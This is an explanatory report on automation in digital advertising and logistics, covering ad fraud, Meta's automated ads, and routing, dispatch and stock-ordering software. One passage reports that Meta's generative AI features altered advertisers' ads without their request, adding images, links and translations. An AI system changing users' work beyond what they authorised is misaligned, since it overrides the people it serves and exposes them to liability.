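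Meta's end-to-end automated campaigns reached an annual run rate of $60 billion in 2025, according to EMARKETER's *Meta expands AI business assistant to all advertisers*. That is roughly 29 percent of Meta's total revenue, which was $51.2 billion in the third quarter of 2025 (Meta, 2026), or about $205 billion a year. Some of the campaign revenue probably came from advertisers who never changed a default. By April 2026, Advantage+ was on by default for campaigns that aim for sales, app downloads or leads (the contact details of possible customers).

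### Meta's plan to make the whole ad

Advertisers using Advantage+ campaigns still had to supply the ad. In June 2025, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that Meta planned to let brands create and target entire ads with AI by the end of 2026 (*Meta aims to fully automate advertising with AI by 2026, WSJ reports*, 2025). Verdict reported that a business would upload a picture of its product and set a budget, and Meta's AI would produce the images, video and text.

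Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had described the same goal without a date. In Stripe's *A conversation with Mark Zuckerberg*, he imagined a business that states its objective, names a price and connects its bank account, after which "we just deliver as many results as we can". The business would delegate everything except the goal and the spending limit.

Meta released parts of this system during 2026. In June it launched a tool, at first for selected advertisers, that generates new ads based on a brand's earlier ads and posts and then tests them (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta launches advanced AI ad features*). In October it announced that its business assistant, a chatbot that had previously given advertisers advice, would be able to generate parts of an ad, update targeting and change budgets (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta introduces new AI-powered tools at Ad Week 2026*). This moved the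 assistant from decision support toward action. Meta then had software for each step in the reported plan, although not every advertiser could use all of it.

### Edits that nobody requested

Some advertisers found that Meta's AI had changed their ads without being asked. Bookshop.org, an online bookseller, found an illustration in one of its ads that nobody at the company had made, because an account update had opted the company into a generative AI feature. Bookshop.org complained that Meta had "'enhanced' (or ruined, really)" the ad, and switched off all of Meta's AI ad features. Exverus, an advertising agency, found translated text, extra links and images generated from its clients' photos, sometimes in campaigns where nobody had enabled these features. It took down live ads to remove the changes, according to *Meta's AI rewrites the ads. From October 30, advertisers carry the risk* (Rijo,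 2026).

The complaints became public on October 22, 2026, eight days before Meta was due to introduce new commercial terms. Adweek, a trade magazine, reported that a new section on AI features would make advertisers "solely responsible" for whatever the features created or changed, even when Meta itself had switched the features on. Advertisers would accept the terms by continuing to use Meta's services for business. *Meta makes advertisers solely responsible for its AI ad edits* (Rijo, 2026) points out that the earlier wording quoted by Adweek also put responsibility on advertisers, but assumed they had chosen to use the tools.

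Meta first postponed the new terms to November 20, then delayed them indefinitely on October 28 (Reuters, *Meta delays indefinitely its rollout of new commercial terms after publishers’ concerns*, 2026). The main objection was to a different clause, which would have let Meta's software collect material from the websites of businesses with accounts. A Norwegian court suspended the terms at the request of 180 media companies, and Britain's competition regulator opened an investigation (Ortutay and Ciobanu, *Meta delays new business terms after outcry over potential web scraping*, 2026). The delay is therefore weak evidence that Meta has reconsidered who should pay for its AI's mistakes. On November 8 the old terms were still in force and Meta had set no new date (EconoTimes, *Meta Pauses Proposed Terms for Websites Linked to Facebook Pages*, 2026).

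The old terms already limit Meta's liability to $100 or the fees the advertiser paid in the previous twelve months, whichever is greater. They also require advertisers to cover Meta's losses if someone else brings a claim over their ads.

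## What failed in automated advertising, and who paid for it?

Software that buys an ad impression has no direct view of the page or the reader. It relies on the seller's description of them and on records of what people did afterwards. Criminals forged the descriptions, and even when the records were genuine, ads often got credit for actions people would have taken anyway.

### Fake readers on fake pages

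In November 2018, US prosecutors charged eight men over two ad fraud schemes called Methbot and 3ve (pronounced "Eve"). The details below come from *Two International Cybercriminal Rings Dismantled and Eight Defendants Indicted*, the announcement by the U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of New York. Methbot ran from September 2014 to December 2016 and worked like this:

1. The men ran a company that posed as an ad network. Other networks agreed to pay it for placing ad tags, pieces of code that call for an ad, on publishers' websites.
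2. The company loaded the tags on more than 1,900 rented servers instead, inside pages it had made up.
3. Software on the servers imitated a person reading each page.
4. Requests for ads went out with this false description, and advertisers paid for the impressions as they would for any others.
5. Each company in the chain kept its fee and passed the rest of the money on to the fake network.

The forgery had an answer for each of the usual checks.

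| What a buyer's software could check | What Methbot supplied |
|---|---|
| Which site the page belongs to | The names of more than 5,000 websites |
| Where the visitor is | More than 650,000 internet addresses, registered to look like home connections |
| Whether the visitor behaves like a person | A fake mouse that scrolled down the page, and videos that stopped partway |
| Whether the visitor has an identity | The appearance of being signed in to Facebook |

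Methbot ran from data centres, where few people browse the web, so it needed false addresses. From December 2015 to October 2018, 3ve avoided that problem by using more than 1.7 million computers that belonged to ordinary people and businesses. Malware on these machines opened hidden browsers and loaded ads in them without the owners noticing.

In 2018, prosecutors alleged that businesses had paid more than $7 million for Methbot's fake ad views and more than $29 million for 3ve's. A jury convicted Methbot's leader, Aleksandr Zhukov, in 2021, and a judge sentenced him to ten years in prison. Publishers lost money too, because forged ad space competed with their real space. In 2017, the Financial Times found several exchanges offering fake ad space under its name, which it estimated was worth about £1 million a month.

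### Why software came to prefer the fakes

Suppose the tent maker from the earlier examples sets its software to get as many clicks as possible for its budget. On a real hiking site, impressions cost $5 per thousand and one reader in a thousand clicks, so a click costs $5. On a fake site, impressions cost $2 per thousand and bots click on five in a thousand, so a click costs 40 cents. The software tries both sites and moves the budget to the fake one. The tent maker's report then shows that the cost of a click has fallen by 92 percent.

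Advertisers can reduce fraud by optimizing for sales instead of clicks, because bots rarely buy anything. But a fraudster can still claim credit for real sales. If a hidden ad loads on an infected computer and the computer's owner later buys the advertised tent, a system that credits any ad recorded as seen before the purchase may credit the hidden one.

### Sites built only to carry ads

Advertisers also paid for ads that real people saw on nearly worthless sites. These made-for-advertising sites exist to collect ad money, and they surround thin content with pop-ups and videos that start by themselves. The Association of National Advertisers (ANA, 2023), a US trade body, analysed 35.5 billion ad impressions that 21 of its member companies bought on the open web for $123 million between September 2022 and January 2023. Made-for-advertising sites received 21 percent of the impressions and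 15 percent of the money.

By those figures, a thousand impressions on these sites cost about $2.47, against $3.73 elsewhere, so buyers who wanted the most impressions per dollar were bound to end up there. The average campaign ran on 44,000 websites, too many for any employee to look through, although ANA thought a few hundred could reach most of the audience. AdExchanger reported ANA's estimate that advertisers spent $13 billion a year on these sites, a figure extrapolated from 21 companies to an $88 billion market.

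The share of spending that goes to made-for-advertising sites has since dropped sharply. ANA (2025) put the median at 0.8 percent in the second quarter of 2025, and ANA's *Programmatic Transparency Benchmark* (2026) put it at 1.1 percent in the first quarter of 2026, a small rise that ANA linked partly to mass-produced AI content. These figures come from different groups of marketers, 21 in 2025 and 66 in 2026, who had arranged access to their own data and so were more likely to be watching for bad sites. The figures also include a lot of television delivered over the internet. But web ads still made up 42 percent of the spending in early 2026, so even if all the made-for-advertising sites were on the web, they took less than 3 percent of web spending. Once buyers knew which sites to exclude, most of this problem was fairly easy to fix, at least for those who tried.

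Advertisers still lose much of their money in other ways. The table shows where $100 went in the second quarter of 2026, based on the *ANA Programmatic Transparency Benchmark* (2026) by Fiducia, which supplies the technology behind the figures.

| Where the money went | Amount |
|---|---|
| Fees and data charges along the chain | $27.20 |
| Ads that never properly appeared on a screen | $10.10 |
| Invalid traffic, meaning views or clicks without genuine human interest | $0.10 |
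| Ads that the software could not measure, plus made-for-advertising sites | About $17.50 |
| Visible, measurable ads shown to people on other sites and apps | $45.10 |

Some of the unmeasured ads probably reached people, so the $17.50 is not all waste. The less successful half of advertisers got $31.10 of good impressions from each $100 spent, compared with $52.30 for the other half.

### How large is ad fraud?

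The ten cents of invalid traffic in that table is far below most published estimates of fraud. *Is This the "3ve" of the Digital Ad Fraud Age?*, a December 2018 note by the law firm Crowell & Moring, gives a range of $6.5 billion to $65 billion for 2017, or 3 to 31 percent of the $209 billion that advertisers spent online worldwide.

Estimates of how much the Methbot scheme took differ widely. White Ops, a company that sells fraud detection, exposed it in December 2016 and estimated that it was taking $3 million to $5 million a day. Prosecutors put the total at $7 million over more than two years, an amount Methbot would have passed in three days at White Ops's lower rate. White Ops multiplied the fake video views it detected by typical prices, while prosecutors counted only payments they could trace to the defendants, so the true figure may lie in between.

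Companies that sell fraud detection gain customers when estimates of fraud are high. Exchanges and platforms benefit from low estimates because they earn fees on the impressions they sell. ANA's figure is closer to a direct measurement, but it covers only advertisers that volunteered and counts only the fraud that detection software recognises. It is good evidence that careful large advertisers now lose little to known kinds of bots, but weak evidence about other advertisers.

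### Credit for sales that would have happened anyway

An ad can reach a real person who really buys and still be a waste of money. Suppose a campaign costs $1,000 and the platform credits it with 100 sales, a reported cost of $10 each. If 80 of those customers would have bought anyway, the ads produced only 20 extra sales at $50 each, which is five times the reported cost. In general:

Cost per extra sale = reported cost per sale ÷ (1 − share of sales that would have happened anyway)

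Automatic bidding can make this worse, because it targets people who are likely to buy. The table shows two groups of 1,000 people who see an ad, assuming the platform credits the ad with every purchase they make.

| Group | Would buy without the ad | Buy after seeing the ad | Credited sales | Extra sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular customers | 95 | 100 | 100 | 5 |
| New customers | 10 | 20 | 20 | 10 |

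A program that bids according to the chance of a sale offers five times as much for the regular customers, although the ad has only half as much effect on them. This can happen without any cheating, because the program is meeting its target, which counts credited sales.

*Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (Blake, Nosko and Tadelis, 2015) reports tests of search ads at eBay. In March 2012, eBay stopped paying for ads on searches for its own name on Yahoo and Microsoft's search engine, but kept them on Google for comparison. About 99.5 percent of the lost ad clicks came back through the free links on the same page.

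eBay then tested ads for ordinary product searches. It switched them off in a random selection of about 30 percent of US media markets for two months and compared sales there with sales elsewhere. A conventional analysis, which looked at how sales moved with ad spending, had suggested a return of more than 1,600 percent, even after adjusting for place and date. The experiment found a return of minus 63 percent, so each dollar of advertising brought back about 37 cents. The margin of error was wide, from minus 124 to minus 3 percent, but all of it was a loss. The ads did bring in new and occasional customers. Most of the money, however, went on clicks by regular customers who would have come to eBay anyway.

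Few companies are as well known as eBay, and a small shop that nobody searches for by name may get much more from its ads. A 2011 study by Google researchers was more favourable to search ads. It covered hundreds of advertisers that had paused theirs and found that free links did not replace 89 percent of the lost ad clicks. But the researchers counted clicks rather than sales, and Google profits when advertisers believe the ads work.

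Advertisers use experiments like eBay's less often than the platforms' own reports. *Only 9% of brands say they excel at unified measurement, Winterberry finds* (Rijo, 2026) describes a survey in which 93 percent of 121 senior US marketers used those reports. Lifesight, which funded the survey, sells an alternative way to measure ads, but the figure is plausible because the reports are free and arrive automatically.

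### Ads beside extremist videos

In February 2017, The Times of London reported that ads for Mercedes-Benz, the supermarket Waitrose and the cancer charity Marie Curie had run on YouTube videos posted by supporters of Islamic State and a neo-Nazi group. People who upload videos can receive a share of the ad money, so the brands had probably helped pay extremists. The advertisers had chosen audiences rather than individual videos, and the software placed their ads on whatever those audiences watched. In March, the British government and several large companies suspended their YouTube ads, and AT&T and Verizon did the same in the United States.

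Google apologised and gave advertisers more control over placement. In January 2018, YouTube began requiring channels to have 1,000 subscribers and 4,000 hours of viewing in the past year before they could earn ad money. As a result, many harmless small channels lost their ad income. News publishers also lost money, because advertisers set their software to keep ads away from upsetting subjects. AdExchanger wrote in 2023 that advertisers carefully avoided news while spending billions on made-for-advertising sites.

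The problem of ads running beside offensive videos ended faster than the other failures, because a reporter could photograph the ad and video together and embarrass the brand the next day. ANA reported that 99.1 percent of the spending in its benchmark went to low-risk surroundings in the third quarter of 2025, though the benchmark covers websites, apps and television, not social networks.

### Who gets to see a job ad

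Ads can reach a skewed audience even when the advertiser chooses a neutral one. For *Discrimination through Optimization*, Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) bought job ads on Facebook and targeted them all at the same broad audience. The people reached by their ads for lumber industry jobs were 90 percent male and 72 percent white. Those reached by ads for supermarket cashier jobs were 85 percent female, and those reached by ads for jobs at taxi companies were 75 percent Black.

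Facebook's auction favoured ads that its software predicted a person would respond to, so the software sent each ad to the people it rated most likely to click. To test whether actual clicks caused the differences in audience, researchers made the pictures in some ads almost completely transparent. People saw a blank image, but a computer could still read it, and the software still sent the ads to different audiences. It had therefore been using the picture to predict responses before anyone clicked. Ads with small budgets also reached fewer women, because rival advertisers paid more to reach them.

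Job seekers and renters who were never shown the ads lost out, and they had no way of knowing. In June 2022, the US Justice Department sued Meta over housing ads and settled at once. Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, the most the law allowed, which was about half a minute of its revenue that year. More importantly, it agreed to build a system that compares the people who have seen a housing ad with everyone eligible to see it, and adjusts delivery when the two groups differ too much by sex or estimated race. Meta agreed to bring the difference by sex down to 10 percentage points or less for 91.7 percent of the ads covered, and the difference by race down to the same level for 81 percent. Court oversight was due to last until June 2026.

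### Scam ads

Advertisers can also commit the fraud. A November 2025 Reuters article, reproduced on the Pulitzer Prizes page *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, described internal Meta documents. In late 2024, Meta projected that ads for scams and banned goods would bring in about 10 percent of that year's revenue, or $16 billion. It estimated that its users saw 15 billion ads a day with clear signs of fraud. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the revenue estimate was "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads, but he did not give a corrected figure.

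Meta's software banned an advertiser only if it calculated at least a 95 percent chance of fraud. Suspected advertisers below that threshold had to pay more to win ad auctions, which Meta called a penalty bid. If the software's estimates were accurate, nine out of ten advertisers it rated 90 percent likely to be frauds were frauds, and Meta kept selling them ads at a higher price. Stone said that scam reports fell and revenue dropped slightly in tests of the penalty.

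The personalisation system added to the harm. Someone who clicked on a scam ad was likely to see more of them, because the system treated the click as a sign of interest, just as it would a click on an ad for a bicycle shop.

According to the documents, in early 2025 the team that vetted advertisers could not take action that would cost Meta more than 0.15 percent of revenue, or about $135 million over six months. Stone said this was not a hard limit. Meta expected fines of up to $1 billion, while the riskiest scam ads alone earned it $3.5 billion every six months.

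The clearest evidence that Meta could have reduced scams further comes from China. A special team cut the share of Meta's Chinese ad revenue that came from banned ads from 19 percent to 9 percent in the second half of 2024. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share was back at about 16 percent. Stone said that the team had always been temporary and that Meta had told its staff to fight scams everywhere. He also said that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58 percent in 18 months, but Meta had still profited from scam ads while the victims bore the losses.

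### Why these failures lasted for years

When Knight Capital's router malfunctioned, Knight itself lost the money, and its staff could watch the loss grow. The flash crash showed up within minutes in prices that every trader was watching, and the exchanges cancelled the worst trades that evening. In advertising, by contrast, failures usually looked like good results. A fake click looked like a cheap one, and ads got credit for sales that would have happened anyway.

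The losses also came in fractions of a cent, spread over thousands of advertisers and billions of impressions. Many companies in the chain earned a fee whether or not the reader was real. A market-wide halt needs a reference price, and impressions have none because each is worth a different amount to each advertiser. Marketing departments had little reason to run experiments like eBay's, because they could lose their budgets if the results were bad.

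Fraudsters also had little to fear. AdExchanger's *Why The DOJ Finally Cracked Down On Ad Fraud* reported that those caught before 2018 usually disappeared and soon started again. Axios' *Authorities stop giant digital ad fraud scheme* (2018) quoted Craig Silverman, the reporter who broke the 3ve story, describing an industry "stealing billions with impunity". Scam victims and overlooked job seekers had no bill to dispute because they were not parties to the sale.

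### Lists, filters and refunds

In 2017 the technical arm of the trade body IAB introduced ads.txt, a public file in which a website names the companies allowed to sell its ad space. If a newspaper lists three sellers, a buyer's software can reject an offer of the newspaper's space from a fourth. These files would have blocked much of Methbot's forgery if the forged sites had published them and buyers had checked them. But some publishers let their lists grow long and stopped checking them. In 2020 the verification company Integral Ad Science reported that a scheme it called 404bot had exploited such lists and taken at least $15 million. Ads.txt also doesn't stop made-for-advertising sites, which list their real sellers.

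Filters screen visitors rather than sellers. Before bidding, a buyer's software can check whether a visitor's computer or internet address has a record of fraud. The 3ve operators' control servers used similar information to check whether security companies had flagged an infected machine. Filtering therefore raised the operators' costs but did not stop them, which took arrests in Malaysia and Estonia. The FBI also had to take control of 23 internet domains and search 89 servers.

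Refunds have recovered only part of the money. In August 2017, The Wall Street Journal reported that Google was repaying advertisers for fake traffic bought through its bidding platform. Google offered only its own fee, about 7 to 10 percent of the price, because the rest had already gone to exchanges and sellers. Refunds work better when someone can check the traffic before buyers pay.

### The case against Google's ad technology

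Publishers complained of losses from auctions in which Google both set rules and took part. It could do this because it owned the main software that publishers use to sell ad space (DFP), a large exchange (AdX) and tools that buyers use. On April 17, 2025, US District Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled that Google had illegally monopolised the markets for publishers' software and for ad exchanges, and had illegally tied the two together. She dismissed a claim about advertisers' networks. Montoya (2026) writes in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* that the judge regarded publishers as the most harmed, because Google had overcharged them through its rules and weakened their control over their own prices.

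On September 2, 2026, Brinkema refused the government's request to make Google sell AdX, calling a forced sale "neither realistic nor needed" (quoted in TechSpot's *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law*). She ordered Google to change its conduct instead. According to the Department of Justice (2026), AdX must send real-time bids to rival publishers' software, and Google must connect its products to Prebid, free software that lets publishers collect bids from many exchanges at once. The court also banned bidding practices that favour Google's own products.

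Montoya calls the order a good first step but doubts it goes far enough. It lasts six years instead of the fifteen the government asked for, and leaves out most of the protection against retaliation. Her most serious point is about Google's record, because the company had repeatedly replaced one unfair rule with another after customers objected. Rules about conduct work only if somebody notices when Google does this again, so much depends on the monitor the court will appoint.

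That monitor had not started work by early October. Rijo (2026), in *DOJ seeks 6 months, Google 12, to open its ad exchange*, reports that the two sides filed a joint draft of the judgment on October 2, which the judge had not signed. They still disagreed about deadlines, the monitor's powers and whether the rules should apply worldwide from the start. The draft covers display ads on ordinary websites but not search, social networks, apps or most video, so it leaves out most of the places where Google's Performance Max campaigns run.

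## How did routing, dispatch and stock ordering pass to software?

Software can both decide on a trade or an advertisement and carry it out, because each is only data, but a parcel has to travel by road. In logistics, software took over deciding which van makes which stops, which driver collects which passenger and how much stock a warehouse holds, while people kept doing the driving, lifting and delivering.

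### Petrol trucks and the savings rule

Dantzig and Ramser (1959), in *The Truck Dispatching Problem*, studied how trucks could deliver petrol from one terminal to many service stations while driving as few miles as possible. This meant choosing which stations each truck should visit, and in what order, so that every station got its delivery. Researchers now call this the vehicle routing problem.

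Nobody can find the best truck routes by listing every possibility, because even a single route through 15 places can take 653,837,184,000 different forms. Dantzig and Ramser joined stations in stages. In their example, with 12 stations and 6,000-gallon trucks, they first paired nearby stations whose combined orders filled no more than half a truckload, then joined the pairs into full loads. A person could do the sums by hand. The answer was usually close to the best one, though the method did not guarantee this, and nobody had yet used it in practice.

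In 1964 Clarke and Wright published a simpler rule. It starts by giving every stop its own trip from the depot, then joins the trips that save the most distance. INFORMS (2014), a professional society for operations research (the mathematics of planning), gives the formula, which in words is:

Saving = depot to first stop + depot to second stop − distance between the stops

Suppose two stops are 10 km and 12 km from the depot and 5 km from each other. Separate trips cover 20 + 24 = 44 km. One combined trip covers 10 + 5 + 12 = 27 km, so it saves 10 + 12 − 5 = 17 km.

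A third stop lies 8 km from the depot on the other side, 15 km from the first stop and 18 km from the second. Joining it to the first stop saves 3 km and joining it to the second saves 2 km. The rule takes the largest saving first, so it joins the first two stops and then, if the truck has room, adds the third next to the first. The rule is quick, but it never undoes a join, so a good early join can force a poor one later.

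### One keystroke at Mobil

Mobil, an American oil company, put a descendant of this work into daily use in 1985. According to *Real-Time, Wide Area Dispatch of Mobil Tank Trucks* (Brown, Ellis and colleagues, 1987), a dispatcher checked the orders a few hours before each shift, updated the list of available trucks and fuels, and assigned any unusual orders by hand. The program then worked out a complete plan, with a terminal, a truck and a place in the sequence for every order, and showed it within about ten seconds. The dispatcher could approve the plan with a single keystroke, or change something and run the program again.

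Mobil's dispatch system was at level 5 on the scale of automation, where the computer carries out its recommendation if a person approves. On the day shift of April 15, 1986, a dispatcher using it needed 30 minutes to plan 116 orders on 30 trucks around Los Angeles. Each dispatcher handled more than twice as many orders as before, and Mobil saved over $2 million a year.

Some of the gain came from calculations that dispatchers had no time to do. Drivers used to fill each compartment to a mark welded inside it, set low enough to keep the truck within the legal weight limit even with the heaviest fuel. The program calculated the real weight from the fuel's temperature and density, which sometimes let a truck carry 5 or 6 percent more. But Brown and colleagues thought the program could not replace the dispatcher, because too much of the job was hard to measure. Mobil therefore avoided the kind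 of risk the London Ambulance Service took in 1992, when its automated dispatch system collapsed within days.

### How UPS drivers used to plan

The parcel company UPS went further and took longer. Before the 2000s, its engineers drew a base route, a fixed path through every street in an area, and kept it for two years or more. Drivers roughly followed it, skipping streets without deliveries and fitting in parcels that UPS had promised by a certain hour. A driver would look at the first few parcels in the van, work out an order, deliver them and repeat.

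In 2003 UPS began to computerise this work. Loaders used printed labels showing which van and shelf each parcel belonged on, and drivers received a list of their parcels on a handheld computer. UPS also started to develop ORION (On-Road Integrated Optimization and Navigation), software that chooses the order of a driver's stops. Planners still decided which van carried each parcel, because the team thought that changing van assignments and stop order at once would be too disruptive. *UPS Optimizes Delivery Routes* (Holland, Levis and colleagues, 2017) describes the project from inside the company.

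Test teams followed the first version's routes in a car and found that drivers could not use them. The order of the stops changed every day and no longer matched the order of the parcels on the shelves. Some shops got their deliveries late in the afternoon, when the driver was supposed to be collecting parcels from them. The maps also put some customers in the wrong place. UPS halted the tests and gave the team 12 months to prove the idea or shut the project down.

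### Why ORION kept routes familiar

The team then spent months building routes by hand, starting with one in Lancaster, Pennsylvania. They discovered that UPS, after about a century of deliveries, had few rules for what made a route good. Their main finding was that a good route should look much like the previous day's.

The new version used past deliveries to give each customer a range of usual positions, such as third to tenth on the route. ORION could place a customer outside that range, but only at a price. It looked for the route with the lowest total:

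Cost = travel + waiting + penalty for lateness + penalty for unusual positions

The team also raised the cost of left turns and of zigzagging across busy streets, which make accidents more likely.

UPS keeps the details secret, but a hypothetical example shows the trade-off between saving miles and keeping stops in their usual order. According to Transport Topics' *UPS Routing Program ORION Helps Drivers Trim Miles, Reduce Costs*, cutting one mile per driver per day was worth $50 million a year. With 55,000 drivers working 250 days each, that is about $3.60 a mile. Suppose a new sequence saves two miles, or $7.20, but puts a shop 12 places later than its usual range. If the penalty is 75 cents a place, it totals $9, which is more than the saving, so the shop stays where it was.

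In October 2007 the team took UPS's vice president of industrial engineering on a demonstration drive. Halfway through, he stopped the ride and asked whether the company had spent years rewarding its drivers for doing the wrong thing.

### From 21 drivers to 55,000

The first full test, in 2008, covered one depot in York, Pennsylvania. The large rollout began about five years later.

| Year | Drivers using ORION |
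|---|---|
| 2008 | 21 |
| 2010 | 268 |
| 2012 | 1,697 |
| 2013 | 7,150 |
| 2014 | 20,094 |
| 2015 | 38,456 |
| 2016 (planned) | 55,000 |

The last figure covers all of UPS's US drivers. By 2018 ORION was running across the whole US system, according to FreightWaves' *UPS’ ORION software doesn’t defy the law of physics*.

Much of the work of deploying ORION, UPS's routing software, went into maps. No commercial map was precise enough, so UPS bought one and corrected it with location records from its vans and handheld computers. Preparing one route took 17 days of one person's work at first, and later took six. Even at six days each, 55,000 routes would take 330,000 days of work, or nearly two years for the 700 people deploying ORION full time.

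UPS put the system's total cost at more than $295 million. It counted $320 million of savings by the end of 2015, and expected to save $300 million to $400 million a year by driving 100 million fewer miles annually once every driver used the system. These are the company's own figures, although a finance group with no stake in the project checked them. The mileage figure is at least consistent with the reduction of six to eight miles per driver per day that FreightWaves reported, since 100 million miles a year is about seven per driver per day.

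### What drivers could still change

Nobody approved an ORION route before it took effect, but the driver could depart from it. This is close to level 6 on the scale, where the software's choice stands unless a person objects. In 2016 UPS still encouraged drivers to use their own judgment. A driver ahead of schedule, for example, could make an extra stop nearby. Planners could also choose how much spare time to leave before a delivery deadline, and could keep a route closer to the base route at Christmas, when the vans are packed.

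Holland and colleagues admit that some drivers could do better than ORION, partly because the software missed things a person would easily notice. A small share of drivers and managers still disliked it, while others found the job easier. INFORMS's *'ORION' delivers success for UPS* (2016) describes a UPS video in which one driver had gone from 110 stops a day to between 115 and 118 in the same time. The software had taken over part of the planning, but the driver still did all the driving and carrying.

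At first, ORION did not change a route after the driver left the depot. If a customer then asked for a noon collection, a supervisor had to phone the driver to add the stop. In January 2020 UPS announced that ORION would recalculate routes during the day as traffic and orders changed. By mid-2021, 97 percent of the vans that used ORION had the new version, which saved two to four miles per driver on top of the original eight, according to Supply Chain Dive. The software now adds the noon collection itself and adjusts the route. UPS had also added turn-by-turn directions, whereas drivers had previously received only the order of their stops.

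Routing software still lacks some of what drivers know. In 2021 Amazon offered a $100,000 prize, in a competition it ran with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, for algorithms that could learn details such as where a driver parks and how to avoid traffic in a particular neighbourhood.

### Two drivers and two passengers

Taxi firms had long employed dispatchers who sent out cars by radio. Ride-hailing apps used software to match drivers with passengers from the start, so they had no dispatchers to replace. Uber's *Matching riders with drivers* explains that the app at first immediately matched each passenger with the closest available driver.

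Suppose two drivers are free and two passengers request rides a few seconds apart. The table shows how long each driver would take to reach each passenger.

| | Passenger 1 | Passenger 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Driver A | 2 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Driver B | 3 minutes | 8 minutes |

If the app sends the nearest car at once, driver A goes to passenger 1. Driver B then has to pick up passenger 2, who waits 8 minutes, and the two pickups take 10 minutes in total. If the app waits for both requests, it can send driver B to passenger 1 and driver A to passenger 2, which cuts the total to 6 minutes. Passenger 1 waits one minute longer, but passenger 2 waits five minutes less.

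Uber and its American rival Lyft now both match in batches. Lyft gathers all the waiting passengers and free drivers every few seconds, according to Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues (2023), in *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders*. The software gives each possible pair a weight that measures how good the match is, and then solves this problem:

Maximise Σ wᵢⱼ × aᵢⱼ

Here wᵢⱼ is the weight for passenger i and driver j, and aᵢⱼ is 1 if the software matches them and 0 if it doesn't. Each passenger and each driver can be in only one match. If the weights simply favour short pickups, the answer in the example is the 6-minute plan.

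The choice of weights matters because drivers can refuse matches. In *Non-Exclusive Notifications for Ride-Hailing at Lyft II* (2026), the standard method multiplies each match's score by the driver's chance of accepting. A match with a score of 10 and a 50% chance of acceptance counts as 5, so it ranks below a match with a score of 8 and a 90% chance, which counts as 7.2.

Sending the nearest car works especially badly when cars are scarce. A driver whose rides last 15 minutes can complete three an hour if each pickup takes 5 minutes, but only two if each pickup takes 15. Fewer cars are then free, so the next pickup takes even longer. Researchers call this spiral a wild goose chase, and Lyft's software can avoid it by delaying or rejecting some requests.

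### Software that sets its own priorities

A ride also determines where the driver ends up. In 2021 Lyft introduced a matching system that estimates what a driver can expect to earn from each place and updates the estimates as rides finish. Engineers used to choose the matching weights and adjust them over time, but the new system changes them itself during the day.

Lyft estimated that the change brought in more than $30 million of extra revenue a year. This is the company's own figure, but its method was sound. Lyft switched whole markets back and forth between the old system and the new one for weeks and compared the periods. If it had instead given the new system to half the passengers in a city, both halves would have competed for the same drivers.

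The Chinese company DiDi has since combined more of the work in one model. Its usual system predicted whether a driver would accept and whether the driver or the passenger would cancel, fed the predictions into a formula that staff had written, and then solved the matching problem. *GenMatch* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaced all three steps with a single trained model that produces the whole batch of assignments. In live tests in five cities outside China, it did better than the existing methods. Separate rules still exclude pairs that are too far apart. In the old formula, staff could read and change how much a short pickup counted against revenue, but a trained model has no equivalent line to edit.

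In DiDi's tests, drivers still decided whether to take each ride, but some platforms penalise drivers who decline. Zhang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *The Design of Centralized Matching Systems on Two-Sided Platforms*, used trip records from a Singapore taxi company to simulate a switch from letting drivers pick their trips to assigning them. In the simulation, drivers earned more on average because they spent less time empty while waiting for a better fare, and passengers got cars sooner. The simulation covers only one company, and earnings don't reflect other reasons for refusing a trip, such as being tired or feeling unsafe in an area. Still, it suggests that letting drivers refuse trips can lower their earnings as a group, even when each refusal makes sense to the driver who makes it.

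### Hands off the Wheel

A shop usually has to order stock before it knows what demand will be. Suppose it pays $6 for a toy, sells it for $10 and gets $4 for any left at the end of the season. Each missed sale costs it $4 of profit and each leftover toy costs it $2. The order that is most profitable on average is the number with a 4 ÷ (4 + 2), or two-thirds, chance of covering demand. If the shop thinks demand is equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 400 toys, it should order 300, more than the average demand of 250.

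The arithmetic of ordering stock is easy once somebody has a forecast. Amazon's vendor managers, who bought from brands, used to forecast demand, decide how much of a product each warehouse needed, negotiate the price and place the order. In 2012 senior managers began to ask whether people had to do this, according to TheWrap's *How Amazon Uses AI to Automate Work at Its Corporate Headquarters*, an excerpt from a book by the journalist Alex Kantrowitz.

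Ralf Herbrich, who joined that November to run machine learning, found that textbook forecasting methods worked on perhaps 1,000 of Amazon's 20 million products. They failed on products that people bought only occasionally. His team tested each new method by simulating the previous year's orders and comparing the result with what Amazon's staff had achieved. Once the forecasts were good enough, Amazon showed them as advice in the vendor managers' own software.

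In 2015, under a programme called Hands off the Wheel, Amazon's system took over placing orders from managers, who then intervened only in exceptional cases. At first they could do so easily, for example by raising an order when a brand was about to start an advertising campaign that the software didn't know about. In the toy example, a campaign that moved likely demand to between 200 and 500 would raise the best order from 300 to 400.

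Amazon then made it harder for managers to override the software. They had to justify each change and sometimes get a senior manager's approval, according to *Amazon began automating warehouses a while ago* (2018), a Bloomberg report in the Los Angeles Times. Amazon also set targets for the share of actions that should involve no person, so each override counted against a target. These changes probably mattered as much as any improvement in the forecasts, because people override software less often when doing so takes extra work.

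Not all the former managers interviewed by reporters regretted the change. Elaine Kwon, who left in 2016, said of the software, "It's a better model". The software could also make mistakes that a person would not. When forecasts for white socks went wrong, Herbrich ordered a review and found that Amazon's data contained 58,000 colour categories, many of them the result of misspellings. Standardising the colours solved the problem, according to TheWrap.

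Amazon was also reducing the managers' role through its marketplace, where outside sellers choose their own stock and prices. The value of goods sold there passed that of the retail team's sales in 2015, and the marketplace's profit margin was 10 percent, compared with 5 percent for the retail team. In annual meetings, one person from the marketplace could report faster growth than a retail team of 15.

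An article on Amazon's website presents the programme as a way to move people to new work rather than to cut jobs. Many vendor managers did move to other roles in the company, although Bloomberg also reported a rare round of layoffs in 2018. Amazon's systems now forecast demand for more than 400 million products a day and decide which products to stock, how many, and at which site.

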